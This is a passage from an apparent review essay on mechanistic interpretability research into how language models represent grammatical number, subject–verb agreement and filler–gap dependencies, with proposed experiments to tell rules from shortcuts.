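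The categories here are ones like "plural" and "past", not grammatical roles like "subject". Adding up the activations of a whole sentence discards which word was plural, so the probes can't test whether the model connects number with the subject. The features also separate the categories imperfectly. Those for singular and masculine overlapped by 40.6%, probably because words like the French *il* (he) are both.

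### From English to Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, had already studied the subject's grammatical number directly. They used Gemma 2B and sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", each in two versions that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. Using activation patching, they found that an attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect at the last token position. The direction in which this head's output varied most separated sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects.

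A neuron in the same layer responds to this signal. It makes words like "are" and "were" more likely when its activation is positive, and words like "is" and "has" more likely when it is negative.

The same head and neuron mattered in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the direction they had found with English sentences to steer the head's output while the model processed Spanish sentences. Adding the direction made the model predict plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model's other likely next words hardly changed. Spanish verbs have their own forms, so the direction can't just encode a list of English verb forms. In a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, the same method weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb but reversed it only after plural subjects.

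Gemma seems to represent grammatical number as two opposite values. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that Pythia instead marked plurals and treated singulars as the absence of a mark. The architecture may be part of the reason, because Gemma's neurons allow large negative activations and standard ones don't. Linguists who hoped to learn from a model which analysis of number is right may therefore get an answer that depends on the model's architecture.

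It also isn't clear whether the direction means "the subject is plural" or "a plural verb comes next". The head writes it in the last column, where both descriptions predict the same verb. A past-tense verb could distinguish these descriptions, since "arrived" is the same in singular and plural. If pushing the direction just before "arrived" also made the model more likely to continue with "and they" than "and he", the direction would carry the number of the subject.

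### When a verb needs an ending

Gidi and colleagues tested many more languages, 29 in all. In 24 of them, the verb changes with its subject, and in four it doesn't change in any of the forms they tested. English is in between. For each language, they used activation patching to score how much every attention head contributed to the right verb form. They then correlated the scores of each pair of languages within the same model.

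Languages with agreement resembled one another much more than they resembled languages without it. The similarity was greatest when Gidi and colleagues measured only how well a head restored the contrast between two endings. In languages with agreement, the most important heads also gave more of their attention to the pronoun (29% against 18%).

In the model, English resembled the other languages with verb agreement more closely in forms like "she goes" than in forms like "I go" and "you go". Separate mechanisms for each language would not explain this difference within English. The similarity seems to depend on whether the verb needs an ending, a distinction that grammarians also make.

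But the experiment used prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb go in present tense: she", which are more like textbook exercises than sentences. The subject was always a pronoun and came right before the verb. A mechanism that looks up the form for "she" in a memorised table would probably do as well as one that finds subjects. Gidi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to ordinary sentences. They also analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly, and left out the multilayer perceptrons.

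### Is agreement one category?

Verbs aren't the only words that agree. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for the units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena of English in seven open models. Their method follows the localisers that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language network. Three kinds of agreement turned out to share many units:

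- subject and verb, as in "These casseroles disgust/*disgusts Kayla"
- a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to, as in "Many girls insulted themselves/*herself"
- determiner and noun, as in "Rachelle had bought that chair/*chairs"

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also report that these units contribute causally to the models' performance, and that different kinds of agreement share units in Russian and Chinese too. Across 57 languages, those with more similar structures shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

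This supports grammarians' practice of grouping the three together. But all three examples also depend on whether something is plural, so the shared units might handle number rather than agreement. This could be tested in Russian, where past-tense verbs agree in gender as well as number. If the units handle agreement, they should matter for both. If they handle number, they should matter less for gender agreement, but they should also matter when nothing has to agree, such as when the model judges whether "the keys" refers to one thing or several.

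Test scores aren't enough to determine whether mechanisms inside models match the categories of grammar. Graichen and colleagues found that models that do well on one kind of grammatical test usually do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. This could be because the tests rely on shared mechanisms, or because larger models with more training data do better at almost everything.

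### When probes and tests disagree

Some results count against a close match between mechanisms inside models and the categories of grammar. Graichen and colleagues cite Agarwal and colleagues (2025), who found that probing for syntax does not explain how well models perform on tests of particular syntactic phenomena.

The review contains a similar mismatch between probing results and model accuracy. After adjusting for the type of model and the resources available for each language, Graichen and colleagues found that models were about 11 percentage points more accurate than average on agreement and about 9 points less accurate on negation. Yet probing studies reported success about equally often for all phenomena. If probes measured what models can do with syntax, these studies should have reported success less often for negation.

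Suppose, for example, that a probe recovers the subject with 95% accuracy from one model and 96% from another, but the first model chooses the right verb in 70% of sentences with an attractor and the second in 90%. Almost all of this difference in verb choice must come from something the probe doesn't measure. The first model might fail to pass the information to the position where it predicts the verb, or another component might outweigh that information there.

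A model that is right 90% of the time despite attractors must have some way of getting the subject's number, so the mismatch isn't evidence that models lack the category. Probes and tests may also cover different things. For example, a probe trained to recover whole sentence trees could miss differences that matter for a single verb.

Rare and invented words are a more direct problem for the claim that models follow rules. Graichen and colleagues, citing Lasri and colleagues (2022), report that models often get worse at agreement, binding (the grammar of words like "himself") and scope when the words are rare or made up. The rule for agreement applies to any noun, so someone who has just learned that wugs are a kind of bird will say "The wugs near the tree are" without having heard it before. The random replacements in Gulordava and colleagues' test did little harm, but they were real words,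 so the model could have learned whether each was singular or plural.

A model can fail on "wugs" in two ways, though. It may not represent the word as a plural noun, perhaps because the tokenizer splits it into odd pieces, or it may represent the plural but not use it when predicting the verb. Only the second failure shows that the model lacks a general rule. To tell them apart, researchers could find the feature that marks plurals in familiar nouns and add it to the model's activations at "wugs". If the model then predicted the right verb, that would show it already had the rule and had only failed to represent "wugs" as plural.

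Agreement circuits show no sign of a separate mechanism for rare nouns. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports 75 such circuits, found by grouping nouns by frequency and searching five models for a circuit for each group. On average, the circuits kept about 90 to 94% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits for common and rare nouns overlapped about as much as circuits from different samples of equally common nouns. This fits a single mechanism that works less reliably on unfamiliar input, although rare nouns are still easier for a model than nouns it has never seen.

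The mechanistic studies in the review that found mixed or negative results generally attribute them to models relying on surface patterns. They describe models as inconsistent when sentence structure changes, weak in languages with little training data, and sometimes worse at syntax after further training for another task.

### How to tell a rule from something simpler

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer-reviewed, argues that models reuse mechanisms for some grammatical behaviours, but that these mechanisms depend on word frequency, involve many components, and are only partly understood. The experiments above fit this view. For grammatical number and filler–gap dependencies, the evidence shows that models use the grammatical information that can be decoded from them, at least in the models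 tested.

The survey also warns that an intervention can activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Removing information is a useful check, because removing it from an inactive pathway wouldn't change the model's output. Agreement passes this check in Pythia-1b, which lost most of its preference for the right verb when Yao and colleagues set a few components to their average values. The filler–gap experiments relied on swaps between sentences, so they would be worth repeating with removal.

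None of these experiments establishes the linguist's rule. For agreement, one reason is the choice of sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet", in the sentence about the executive, and in "The parents near the cars", which Brinkmann and colleagues used, the subject is also the first noun. A model could get all of these right by remembering whether the first noun was plural. Other sentences would separate the possibilities. The table shows which verb a model should predict if the component that decides between "is" and "are" responds to each of three properties:

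| Beginning of the sentence | Some noun is plural | The first noun is plural | The subject is plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | are | is | is |
| Near the keys, the cabinet | are | are | is |
| The key and the cabinet | is | is | are |

The last row is the hardest for a simple mechanism because neither noun is plural. The model can't copy the right answer from either noun, so it has to compute that the whole phrase is plural, as a linguist's rule would.

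A model could choose all four verbs correctly while using different components for different rows. To check, researchers would find the direction for number using ordinary sentences like the one in the first row, then change the value along that same direction in the other rows. If making it singular after "The key and the cabinet" changed "are" to "is", the model would be using one number signal for both kinds of subject.

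Even then, several unrelated shortcuts might feed into the same direction just before the verb, each for its own kind of sentence. The model would then have a category of plural subjects but no general way to identify its members. To find out, researchers would have to trace the signal back to the components that calculate it and check whether they are the same in "Near the keys, the cabinet" and "The key and the cabinet".

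For filler–gap dependencies, a good test is to look for places where the intervention should *fail*. A filler can be the object of a verb in some embedded clauses but not in others:

- I know who the man said he liked.
- *I know who the man left because he liked.

Linguists use the term "islands" for structures that block the dependency, such as the clause with "because". Islands are fairly difficult for models, with median scores below 75% on BLiMP. Researchers could apply Boguraev and colleagues' direction to "I know that the man said he liked" and "I know that the man left because he liked". If the model has learned the linguist's rule, the intervention should make a full stop much more likely after the first and have little effect on the second. If the direction only makes the model leave out the next object, it should work equally well on both.

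Futrell and Mahowald would probably not be too troubled if the intervention worked inside islands. They accept that models sometimes analyse sentences wrongly and don't always generalise as people do, and they claim only that models represent the kinds of structure linguists describe. But that result would reduce what linguistics can explain about the model. Linguists would have supplied the sentences and the question, but the model would be relying on something like "skip the next object", which isn't a category in any grammar of English.
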